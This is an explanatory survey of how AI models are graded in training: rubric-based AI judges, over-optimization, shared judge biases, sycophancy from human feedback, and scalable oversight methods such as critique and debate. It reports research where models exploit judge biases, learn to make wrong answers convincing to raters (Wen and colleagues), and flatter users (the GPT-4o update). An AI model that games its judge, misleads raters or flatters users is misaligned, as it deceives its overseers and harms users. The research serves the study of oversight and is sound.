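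*BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, raises a problem more specific to training. On average, its AI judge's marks were within 0.01 points of the human reviewers'. But when the researchers tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace the expert who had created a task, it passed on human-written solutions but failed on AI-written ones. The correlation for whether a solution reached the right result fell from 0.76 to 0.62. The sample of reviewers was small, but training involves grading only AI-written work, so agreement on human-written answers may be a poor guide to how well a judge would grade in training.

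### When a model trains against the judge

Most of these studies test judges on answers from models that weren't trained to score well with that judge. Such training changes the answers, and the score may rise along with real quality at first, then keep rising while quality stalls or falls. Training past that point is called *over-optimization*. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces the finding to a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained against a learned reward model and tracked the score from a second, more trusted one.

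Mahmoud and colleagues looked for it in rubric training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers. They then had three leading models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected.

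With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the apparent progress on medical questions was false. Nothing in the weak judge's score indicated that training should stop, but the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

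The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer did only part of what the criterion required (36%). For the shop, a judge might accept a memo that mentions a written demand when the criterion requires a demand and a date for payment.
- The judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it (35%). "Act promptly" might count as giving the deadline.
- The judge accepted something on the same topic but not the same point (29%), such as the deadline for a different kind of claim.

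The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

Improving the judge didn't fix the problem of memo A, though. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the reference models picked the answer from after training on 85.8% of questions, but without it they picked the answer from before training on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

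The rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones.

No doctor compared these answers, so the reference models may simply be biased against long ones. The rise in wrong claims makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, although AI models also counted those claims. An automated system also generated the training rubrics, which had no negative weights. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and things to avoid, so rubrics written by experts might do better. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding negative criteria but haven't tested this.

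*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria during training, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. But this can't penalize the invented court case if no criterion covers invented cases. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

### Written principles

Writing a rubric for each task takes a lot of an expert's time. Developers can instead write a single list of principles and have an AI model apply it to everything, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional AI*. A model criticized its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the developers used the rewritten answers for demonstration training. A model then compared pairs of new answers according to the principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the preferences about helpfulness.

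*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats principles and rubrics as the same thing at different levels of detail. It represents a list of principles as $P(\mathcal{R})$, a distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen the task, and a rubric for task $x$ as a draw from $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$. For example, once the task is the shop's memo, a lawyer or an AI model can turn the principle "don't mislead people about their legal position" into the criterion "states that the deadline for suing is three years".

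When an AI model judges the work, people still choose and revise the principles, but they no longer decide which of two conflicting principles matters more, unless they have written that down too. The method preserves people's values better than their knowledge. The principle "don't mislead people" expresses what its writer wants, but it helps with memo A only if the AI judge knows the deadline.

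That probably makes principles less suited to specialist work than to questions such as whether an answer is rude or dangerous, which a capable model can often judge from the answer itself. Some newer systems also revise their criteria during training as the model's answers change. Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops in which the criteria drift and the system relies more and more on its own judge.

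Brown would reserve three questions for human experts: whether the behaviour is good, whether it serves the intended goal, and whether it is an acceptable way to pursue that goal. AI systems would do the rest, including searching records of real use for failures and refining the checks. People can answer these questions in general with a list of principles, but somebody has to look at what the trained model does to see whether the answers are right in practice.

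### Biases and shared mistakes

AI judges can favour answers for reasons other than quality. They may prefer longer answers, or answers in a certain position, according to earlier work cited in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Human judges sometimes have the same biases. DeepSeek's practice of repeating each comparison in random order, described earlier, guards against position bias. Length bias is harder to correct because a longer answer may be better.

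Even a small bias in a judge can matter during training if the model finds it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. They distinguish how easily a model discovers a bias from how much it can gain from it. Planting known biases is useful because an ordinary judge has many biases at once, and researchers can't easily tell which one a model is exploiting.

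AI judges also tend to favour their own work. GDPval's automatic grader was a version of GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts when assessing capable OpenAI models. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that resemble them, so using a different company's model as the judge may not remove the bias.

To measure resemblance, they looked at how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect. A simple version of the measure is

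$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will coincide on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually coincide on 94%, then $k$ is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues' full measure also considers which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

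Researchers had nine models judge other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Across all pairs, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with adjusted correlations ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

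One explanation is that a judge with no answer key relies on its own answers, so it will accept a mistake it would make itself. If the shop's judge would also give the deadline as six years, memo A will look right.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison used multiple-choice questions, so it can't show whether the trend has continued. But newer studies still find a great deal of overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

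$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is now the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of questions. Human annotators' mistakes also overlap, but less. Kohli puts the corresponding figure for people at 5.8 votes. The test used short, often ambiguous questions rather than professional work, but the nine judges were also worth about two votes when choosing the better of two answers. The result also gives less reason to trust the three-model panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, since its members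 may have missed some of the same false credits.

A judge of a different design doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models designed for making decisions, and found that language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Switching to the vendors' more expensive models didn't remove the overlap. The study couldn't establish whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, or marking conventions missing from the rubric. If missing conventions were the cause, some of the "errors" are faults in the rubrics, and better instructions would fix them.

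### Stretching scarce expert feedback

A judge that is cheap to run is easy to exploit, and an expert can't read enough answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried combining the two by having a cheap judge score every attempt and an expert repeatedly correct the judge. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, which covers methods for supervising AI work that people can't reliably judge unaided or, as in this paper, can't judge in sufficient quantity.

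The experiments used two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word short stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A stronger AI model stood in for the human expert: Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. For each piece it read, the stand-in wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. A separate judge, whose scores served as the proxy reward, started as a copy of the model in training.

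Ye and Benton first found out how much the model could improve if the expert scored every attempt. This took on the order of 100,000 expert readings, and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then reported other methods by their *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with full expert feedback} - \text{starting score}}$$

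Training against the cheap judge with no corrections recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 of the 39 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 of the 18). Both figures are from the best point before over-optimization, which began within a few hundred steps.

Their first method corrects the cheap judge by changing its prompt:

1. The expert critiques a sample of the model's latest work.
2. The same AI model that plays the expert writes several rubrics from those critiques. The researchers keep the three whose scores best match the expert's.
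3. The model trains for 50 steps against the cheap judge, which uses those rubrics.
4. The expert scores about 100 new pieces. If the average hasn't fallen significantly, training continues from step 3. If it has, the model has begun to over-optimize, and the process returns to step 1 for fresh critiques and new rubrics.

The second method fine-tunes the cheap judge on demonstrations so that it writes critiques and scores like the expert's. These judges were harder to exploit, so Ye and Benton collected new critiques and updated the judge at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps, rather than waiting for over-optimization.

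| Setting | Cheap judge | Gap recovered | Expert readings, compared with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Uncorrected | 8% | |
| Stories | New prompts | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, less feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Stories | Fine-tuned, more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer |
| Plans | Uncorrected | 39% | |
| Plans | New prompts | About 35% | About 30 times fewer |
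| Plans | Fine-tuned | 100% | 10 times fewer |

New prompts clearly helped with stories, but for plans they did no better than leaving the judge unchanged. In both settings, nearly all the improvement came with the first set of rubrics, and later sets added little. Fine-tuning worked much better, but it needed thousands of critiques. Training the story judge on only a few made it agree with the expert less than before.

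Two further experiments with stories help explain why fine-tuning worked. When the judge learned only from the expert's scores, the model began to over-optimize within 200 steps of every update. When the judge learned only from the expert's critiques, it did as well as when it learned from both. An expert's critiques seem to be much more useful than the scores. This is encouraging because people often find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves a 62 or a 67.

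Ye and Benton also restarted training from the beginning with judges from different stages. The judge given critiques only of the untrained model's stories couldn't recover the full gap, but judges from later stages could. This is good evidence for collecting fresh feedback during training, because the model starts to write in ways the first batch of critiques didn't cover.

Even with these savings, people would have a lot to read. The prompted story judge used about 3,000 expert readings. Fifty times as many is about 150,000, and a third of that is 50,000. If a human editor took half an hour to read and critique each story, full recovery would require 25,000 hours, or over $2 million at $86 an hour. Recovering 80% with a twentieth of the 150,000 readings would take about 3,750 hours. A leading developer could afford either, but it might be harder to hire enough people whose judgment it trusts.

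### What the stand-in expert leaves untested

Researchers call this kind of experiment *sandwiching*, because the model in training is weaker than the expert who checks the method. Using an AI as the expert made it possible to collect 100,000 judgments for comparison, which would have been impractical with people. It also means no human feedback trained any of these models.

Human experts may be harder to learn from. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* differed by an average of 23.5 points on the same scale. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures one judge's inconsistency and the second measures disagreement between two people on a different task. Still, a developer would probably need several experts and would have to decide whose view the cheap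 judge should learn. People also get tired and may write shorter critiques after the first hundred stories.

The cheap judge may also have had an unusually easy job because it was a language model learning to imitate another language model. For the plans, both models came from Anthropic. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that such models already share many mistakes, so the judge might need more examples to learn a person's taste. Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, so the exact savings are uncertain.

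The researchers also treat the expert's score as the true quality of the work. If Opus, the expert, overlooks a flaw in a research plan, a method that trains the model to repeat the flaw can still recover 100% of the gap. Training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the model's output collapse into repetitive patterns, so the researchers had to choose by hand where to stop. They defined full performance as the model's performance at that point, so recovering 100% of the gap means matching what the model could learn from the expert's scores before they became unreliable.

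## Whether human judgment limits what AI can learn

If an expert marks down a good research plan because it looks strange, an automated judge that copies the expert will teach the model to avoid similar plans. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that this limits how far AI can get by learning from people. David Silver led DeepMind's work on programs that play Go, and Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

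### The argument

Their case has six steps:

1. Training makes a model do more of whatever earns a reward.
2. When the reward is an expert's approval, the expert usually gives it before anyone knows what the behaviour leads to. Silver and Sutton call this *prejudgement*.
3. Some of the best strategies don't look good to experts in advance.
4. A model that trains on approval therefore won't learn those strategies, however long it trains.
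5. The world supplies signals that don't depend on anyone recognising a good strategy, such as exam results, the strength of a material or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.
6. To go beyond what people know, a model should learn from these signals, which Silver and Sutton call *grounded rewards*.

Suppose a model can recommend one of two exercise plans for back pain. A familiar plan helps 60% of patients, and 90% of physiotherapists who read it approve it. An odd-looking plan helps 80% of patients, but only 30% of physiotherapists approve it. Training on approval favours the familiar plan, while training on patients' recovery favours the odd-looking one.

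People can still supply a grounded reward. For Silver and Sutton, a user's report that a cake tasted good is grounded because the user has eaten it, but an expert's opinion of the recipe is not. So they object to people judging something before seeing the result.

They also argue from history that a model trained to match expert answers 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and one trained 5,000 years ago might have explained it through spirits. Experts moved past each view by running experiments and observing the results, which a model that learns only from expert opinion can't do.

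Training on human approval limits an AI to what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. The contractors who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing video clips probably couldn't have controlled its joints themselves.

### Who decided what counts as winning

The standard example of a model surpassing human judgment comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its reward depended on who won. It found new strategies that changed how people play both games. If strong players had scored each move instead, they would probably have marked down some moves that broke with accepted theory.

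But people wrote the rules of Go, including how to score the final board and how many extra points to give the player who moves second. AlphaZero didn't need people to tell it which moves were good, but it relied entirely on their definition of a win. That definition is unusually complete, since the rules determine the winner of every finished game. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones.

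They think AI systems can now make that jump, and they cite mathematics as evidence. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The reward was again precise, so AlphaProof's results support the method more strongly in mathematics than in medicine or politics. Silver also has a financial interest in the answer. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his start-up, valued at $5 billion, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs.

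### The part left to users

Silver and Sutton would still give people a role. In the system they sketch, a user sets a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network turns the goal into a score by combining measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, which adjusts how the network combines the measurements. The model can learn from thousands of measurements for each report.

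They hope the same feedback will correct badly chosen rewards. If a model starts turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern should change its reward before it uses up the Earth's resources. They concede that this doesn't guarantee success. A reply on an online forum, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts their forecast of what such systems could do but strongly disputes that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them follow human wishes.

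The correction works only if people notice that something is wrong and report it accurately. A user who enjoys praise may be most satisfied with a fitness assistant that gives bad advice and a lot of encouragement.

### How training amplifies a rater's mistakes

Models that tell users what they want to hear, even when it's wrong, are *sycophantic*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when learning from human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In a simplified version of their result, suppose a user states a false belief and the reward model gives every answer that agrees with it a score $\Delta$ higher than every answer that corrects it. If $p$ is the share of answers that agree before training, and $q$ is the share afterwards, then

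$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes the model towards high scores.

If raters choose the agreeing answer only 55% of the time, the gap is about 0.2 points. A model that agrees with the false belief in 20% of its answers before training will then agree in 65% of them at $\beta = 10$ and 93% at $\beta = 20$. If raters instead choose the *correcting* answer 55% of the time, agreement falls from 20% to about 3% at $\beta = 10$. Training amplifies good judgment as well as bad, so which way raters lean is important even when the lean is slight.

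Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a model's reply. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave agreement a higher average score than correction. When the researchers generated more answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

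Human raters' preference for agreement looks weaker in a study from Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how far responses in three sets of human preference data validated what the user had said. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response was less validating from the share in which it was more validating:

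| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, and a good rater should prefer agreement there. This is fairly strong evidence that people don't generally reward flattery, but it's also a reason to worry about particular cases, such as users judging answers about their own conduct.

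The Chatbot Arena result fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and when the user is the rater, the mistake is always shared. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't confirm the conjecture.

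Some preferences may also be too weak to carry much information. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response the person had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. People failed to notice the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose an answer about how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

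This result suggests that many raters have no firm view. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because nobody swaps responses like this in ordinary training. Wu also found that developers could easily miss the damage from bad labels. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one point. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs, where people are probably least sure, nearly destroyed the signal.

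Hiring more raters helps if their mistakes are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same mistakes, in which case checking whether they agree won't expose the problem.

### Convincing without being correct

Raters might also accept work because a model has learned to make wrong answers look right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models of 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

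For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on this task and the other on general preferences. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated the human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong work that judges accepted |
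|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward, human judges did worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, and many wrong ones passed every test the judges wrote.

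The study became a common citation for the view that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but its setup had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and described the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. During training, the software had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, it could earn more reward only by making its answers more convincing.

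When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human trials. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a second version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. They add that training software commonly cuts long inputs short.

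That defence supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the original title. Training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate when its judge can't tell whether an answer is true. The study doesn't show that preference training usually has this effect. People also judged poorly under time pressure in the human trials, accepting 30 to 47% of the wrong work even before the model had this training.

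### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI saw a related problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results from users.

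By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over problems with honesty or personality even when its metrics were good. OpenAI had earlier blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's own *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* also describes plans to change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy.

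The episode supports Silver and Sutton's view that approval is a poor reward. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice to quit a job doesn't yet know how quitting will turn out. But the episode also creates a problem for their proposal, which includes "likes" among its grounded signals and relies on user satisfaction to correct the other rewards. User satisfaction is close to what misled OpenAI, while the people who noticed something wrong before the release were experts using their own judgment.

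Sycophancy also has causes that better raters wouldn't remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching description of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. They also trained a small model against an AI judge, and rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played those values down.

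### When checking is easier than producing

One reply to Silver and Sutton is that people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Proofs, too, are often easier to check than to find. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof's proofs were quite unlike those of human mathematicians, which didn't matter because a program could check every step.

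For professional work, the advantage of judging over doing is smaller but still useful. The experts in GDPval compared finished pieces in much less time than it took to produce them, but they often disagreed about which was better.

The reply fails when a reader can't see the important facts in the work itself. Suppose a model writes a 40-page report recommending that a city charge drivers to enter its centre. A reader can check the arithmetic and the citations in an afternoon. To find out whether the traffic forecast is right, the reader would have to redo the modelling, and even then might only learn that two models disagree. Ruling out every important mistake in a report can take as much work as writing the report, even though one example is enough to show that it contains a mistake.

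Time limits also affect human judgment. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs and write their own tests, but ten minutes wasn't enough to find the inputs that made the programs fail. They might have done better with help or more time.

### Judging the result afterwards

People can also wait to grade the work until they see its results. The owner of the online shop may not know whether a legal memo is sound, but will know within a few months whether the supplier returned the money. A person still does the grading, but without prejudgement. One result is weak evidence, since the supplier might have paid anyway, but over many cases better memos should recover more money.

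Medical outcomes can take far too long to measure for reinforcement learning, which can use millions of scores. Suppose a new treatment lowers the risk of dying within ten years from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a trial must follow about 3,200 patients in each group for ten years. Silver and Sutton accept that drug trials can't finish overnight, and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

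A developer who doesn't want to wait to see how long patients live could reward the model for lowering their blood pressure within a month. Blood pressure is a real measurement, but the reward is again a proxy. People no longer judge the treatment in advance, but they still have to judge that lowering blood pressure will help patients live longer. If a treatment lowers blood pressure but damages the kidneys, the model will learn to recommend it.

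The city can measure traffic after introducing the charge, but it can't observe what traffic would have been without it. A recession in the same year could reduce traffic and make a bad policy look good. Some policies are also too harmful to try just to provide a training signal.

For proofs, this reply has nothing to add, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what happens later.

### Choosing what to measure

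Even a perfect measurement of results can't determine which results matter. Suppose a city's congestion charge shortens the average journey by four minutes and reduces air pollution, but costs a low-paid night cleaner a day's wages every month. A model rewarded for shortening journeys will recommend the charge, while one rewarded for raising the disposable income of the poorest residents may oppose it. More data can improve both models' forecasts, but it can't settle how many minutes are worth a day's wages.

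Medicine also has this problem, since some patients would accept a shorter life in exchange for less pain. Researchers make such choices even in experiments that appear not to involve people. Kuba and colleagues called their self-play method "data-free", but they chose its reward model and wrote its quality criteria.

Silver and Sutton largely accept this point, since their proposal lets users set the goals. But a user who asks to get fitter hasn't said how much sleep they would give up for an early run. A network would fill in that detail and learn from the user's reactions whether it guessed well.

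Choosing a measure requires much less ongoing human work in mathematics. Once people had settled what counts as a valid proof, the same rules could score 100 million of AlphaProof's attempts. People still choose which statements are worth proving, but this is little work compared with judging the proofs.

### Which kind of human role is at risk

The argument mainly weakens the case for using human judgment as the standard for *how* to reach a goal. If patients recover on the odd-looking exercise plan, the physiotherapists' low opinion of it shouldn't count against it. Experts could also lose work wherever results are quick and cheap to get and hard to fake, because developers then don't need to pay them to predict those results. Where results are slow or disputed, developers will still need people to judge work before its results are in, despite the errors described above.

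This argument is much weaker when applied to human judgment about which goals are worth reaching. AlphaZero's success gives no reason to let a program redefine winning, and a city can't determine from a traffic forecast what it owes its night cleaners.

The argument is also no reason to take away people's authority to change or stop the training, which Silver and Sutton want to keep. But they admit that systems acting on their own for long periods will, by default, give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that reason in non-human ways may be harder to interpret. If a city council couldn't follow a model's reasons for recommending the charge, it could still cancel the charge, but it might not learn for years that it should.

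## Helping people judge work beyond their own ability

The council could use another AI system to help it judge a 40-page report on congestion charging. That system could point out mistakes, split the report into parts small enough to check, or argue with the system that wrote the report. A developer could also train a model on the council's imperfect verdicts and hope that the model learns to write better reports than the council can recognise. These are the main methods of scalable oversight, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

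### Critiques, smaller parts and imperfect labels

A critique is the simplest kind of help. A second model reads the report and lists possible mistakes, such as a traffic forecast that leaves out delivery vans, for the council to check. This works if the critic finds the mistakes that matter and the council can tell real mistakes from invented ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes made up problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticize, so it is unclear whether critics keep up as models improve.

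With decomposition, the council judges one small question at a time. Researchers proposed two versions in 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help with the parts. Decomposition assumes that someone who can judge every part can judge the whole. But if the report contains 200 claims and the council judges each one correctly 99% of the time, it has only a 13% chance of judging them all correctly. The report can also be wrong even if every part looks reasonable on its own. For example, its traffic forecast might assume that most drivers switch to buses, while its budget assumes that they keep driving and pay the charge.

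There is little direct evidence about decomposition in training. In a loosely related experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) had a model write its mathematics solutions as short numbered steps so that an AI judge could check them one by one. The model's accuracy peaked lower than it did without the steps, and then fell faster. But the judge still gave a single verdict on each solution, so the experiment tested formatting more than decomposition.

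In *weak-to-strong training*, a weak supervisor labels examples without help, and a stronger model trains on the labels, mistakes included. Suppose a bookkeeper marks 1,000 legal memos as sound or unsound and gets 150 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, the strong model can't predict them. The easiest pattern for it to learn may then be whether a memo is really sound, and it could outperform the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper instead rejects every memo that uses unfamiliar legal terms, the strong model can learn that rule exactly.

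The method assumes that the strong model already has some grasp of what the supervisor is trying to judge, and that the supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues as showing that a weaker model's labels can, in principle, draw out a stronger model's abilities. A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues is less encouraging. When they cut the training data to a fifth, a model trained on correct answers in mathematics did much worse on new problems, while a model trained to please an AI judge lost less of its ability to do so. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question. If that holds for labels too, a supervisor's mistakes could be easier to learn than the truth.

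### One debate, turn by turn

In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debate could also save the judge a lot of reading. If each exchange halves the part of the argument in dispute, eight exchanges are enough to isolate one claim among 200, and the judge has to settle only that claim.

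Kenton and colleagues publish an example from their training runs, a question about three positive numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The sum of the ratios $x/y$, $y/z$ and $z/x$, plus the sum of the inverted ratios $y/x$, $z/y$ and $x/z$, is 8. The task was to find the smallest possible product of the two sums.

The solver called the first total $E$, which makes the second $8-E$ and the product $E(8-E)$. This product shrinks as $E$ moves away from 4, so the solver had to find how far from 4 $E$ can be. It wrote a cubic equation whose three solutions are $x/y$, $y/z$ and $z/x$. It then applied a condition that any cubic with three real solutions must meet, found that $E$ must be at least 3.62, and gave an answer of about 15.86.

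The critic, limited to 100 words, objected that when $E$ is 3.62, the cubic has only one real solution, so no real numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ produce the solver's answer.

The judge can settle the dispute without solving the original problem. At the edge of the solver's condition, a cubic can have three real solutions only if they are all equal. The three ratios always multiply to 1, because every letter cancels. If they are equal, each must be 1, so they add up to 3, not 3.62. The critic is therefore right, and the judge doesn't need to check the rest of the solver's algebra.

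The judge ruled against the solver, but only after rechecking much of the algebra. The correct answer is $22\sqrt{11}-57$, or about 15.97. The wrong answer is within 1% of that, so checking whether the number looked plausible would not have caught the mistake.

A short objection settles an argument only if the judge checks it. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated the program's output. The judge responded with a table that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

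Debate also fails if nobody can locate the flaw. Theorists worry about *obfuscated arguments*, which are persuasive but too hard for the judge to evaluate. In a traffic model with thousands of small assumptions, an honest critic might know the forecast is wrong but be unable to say which assumption is responsible.

### When people are the judges

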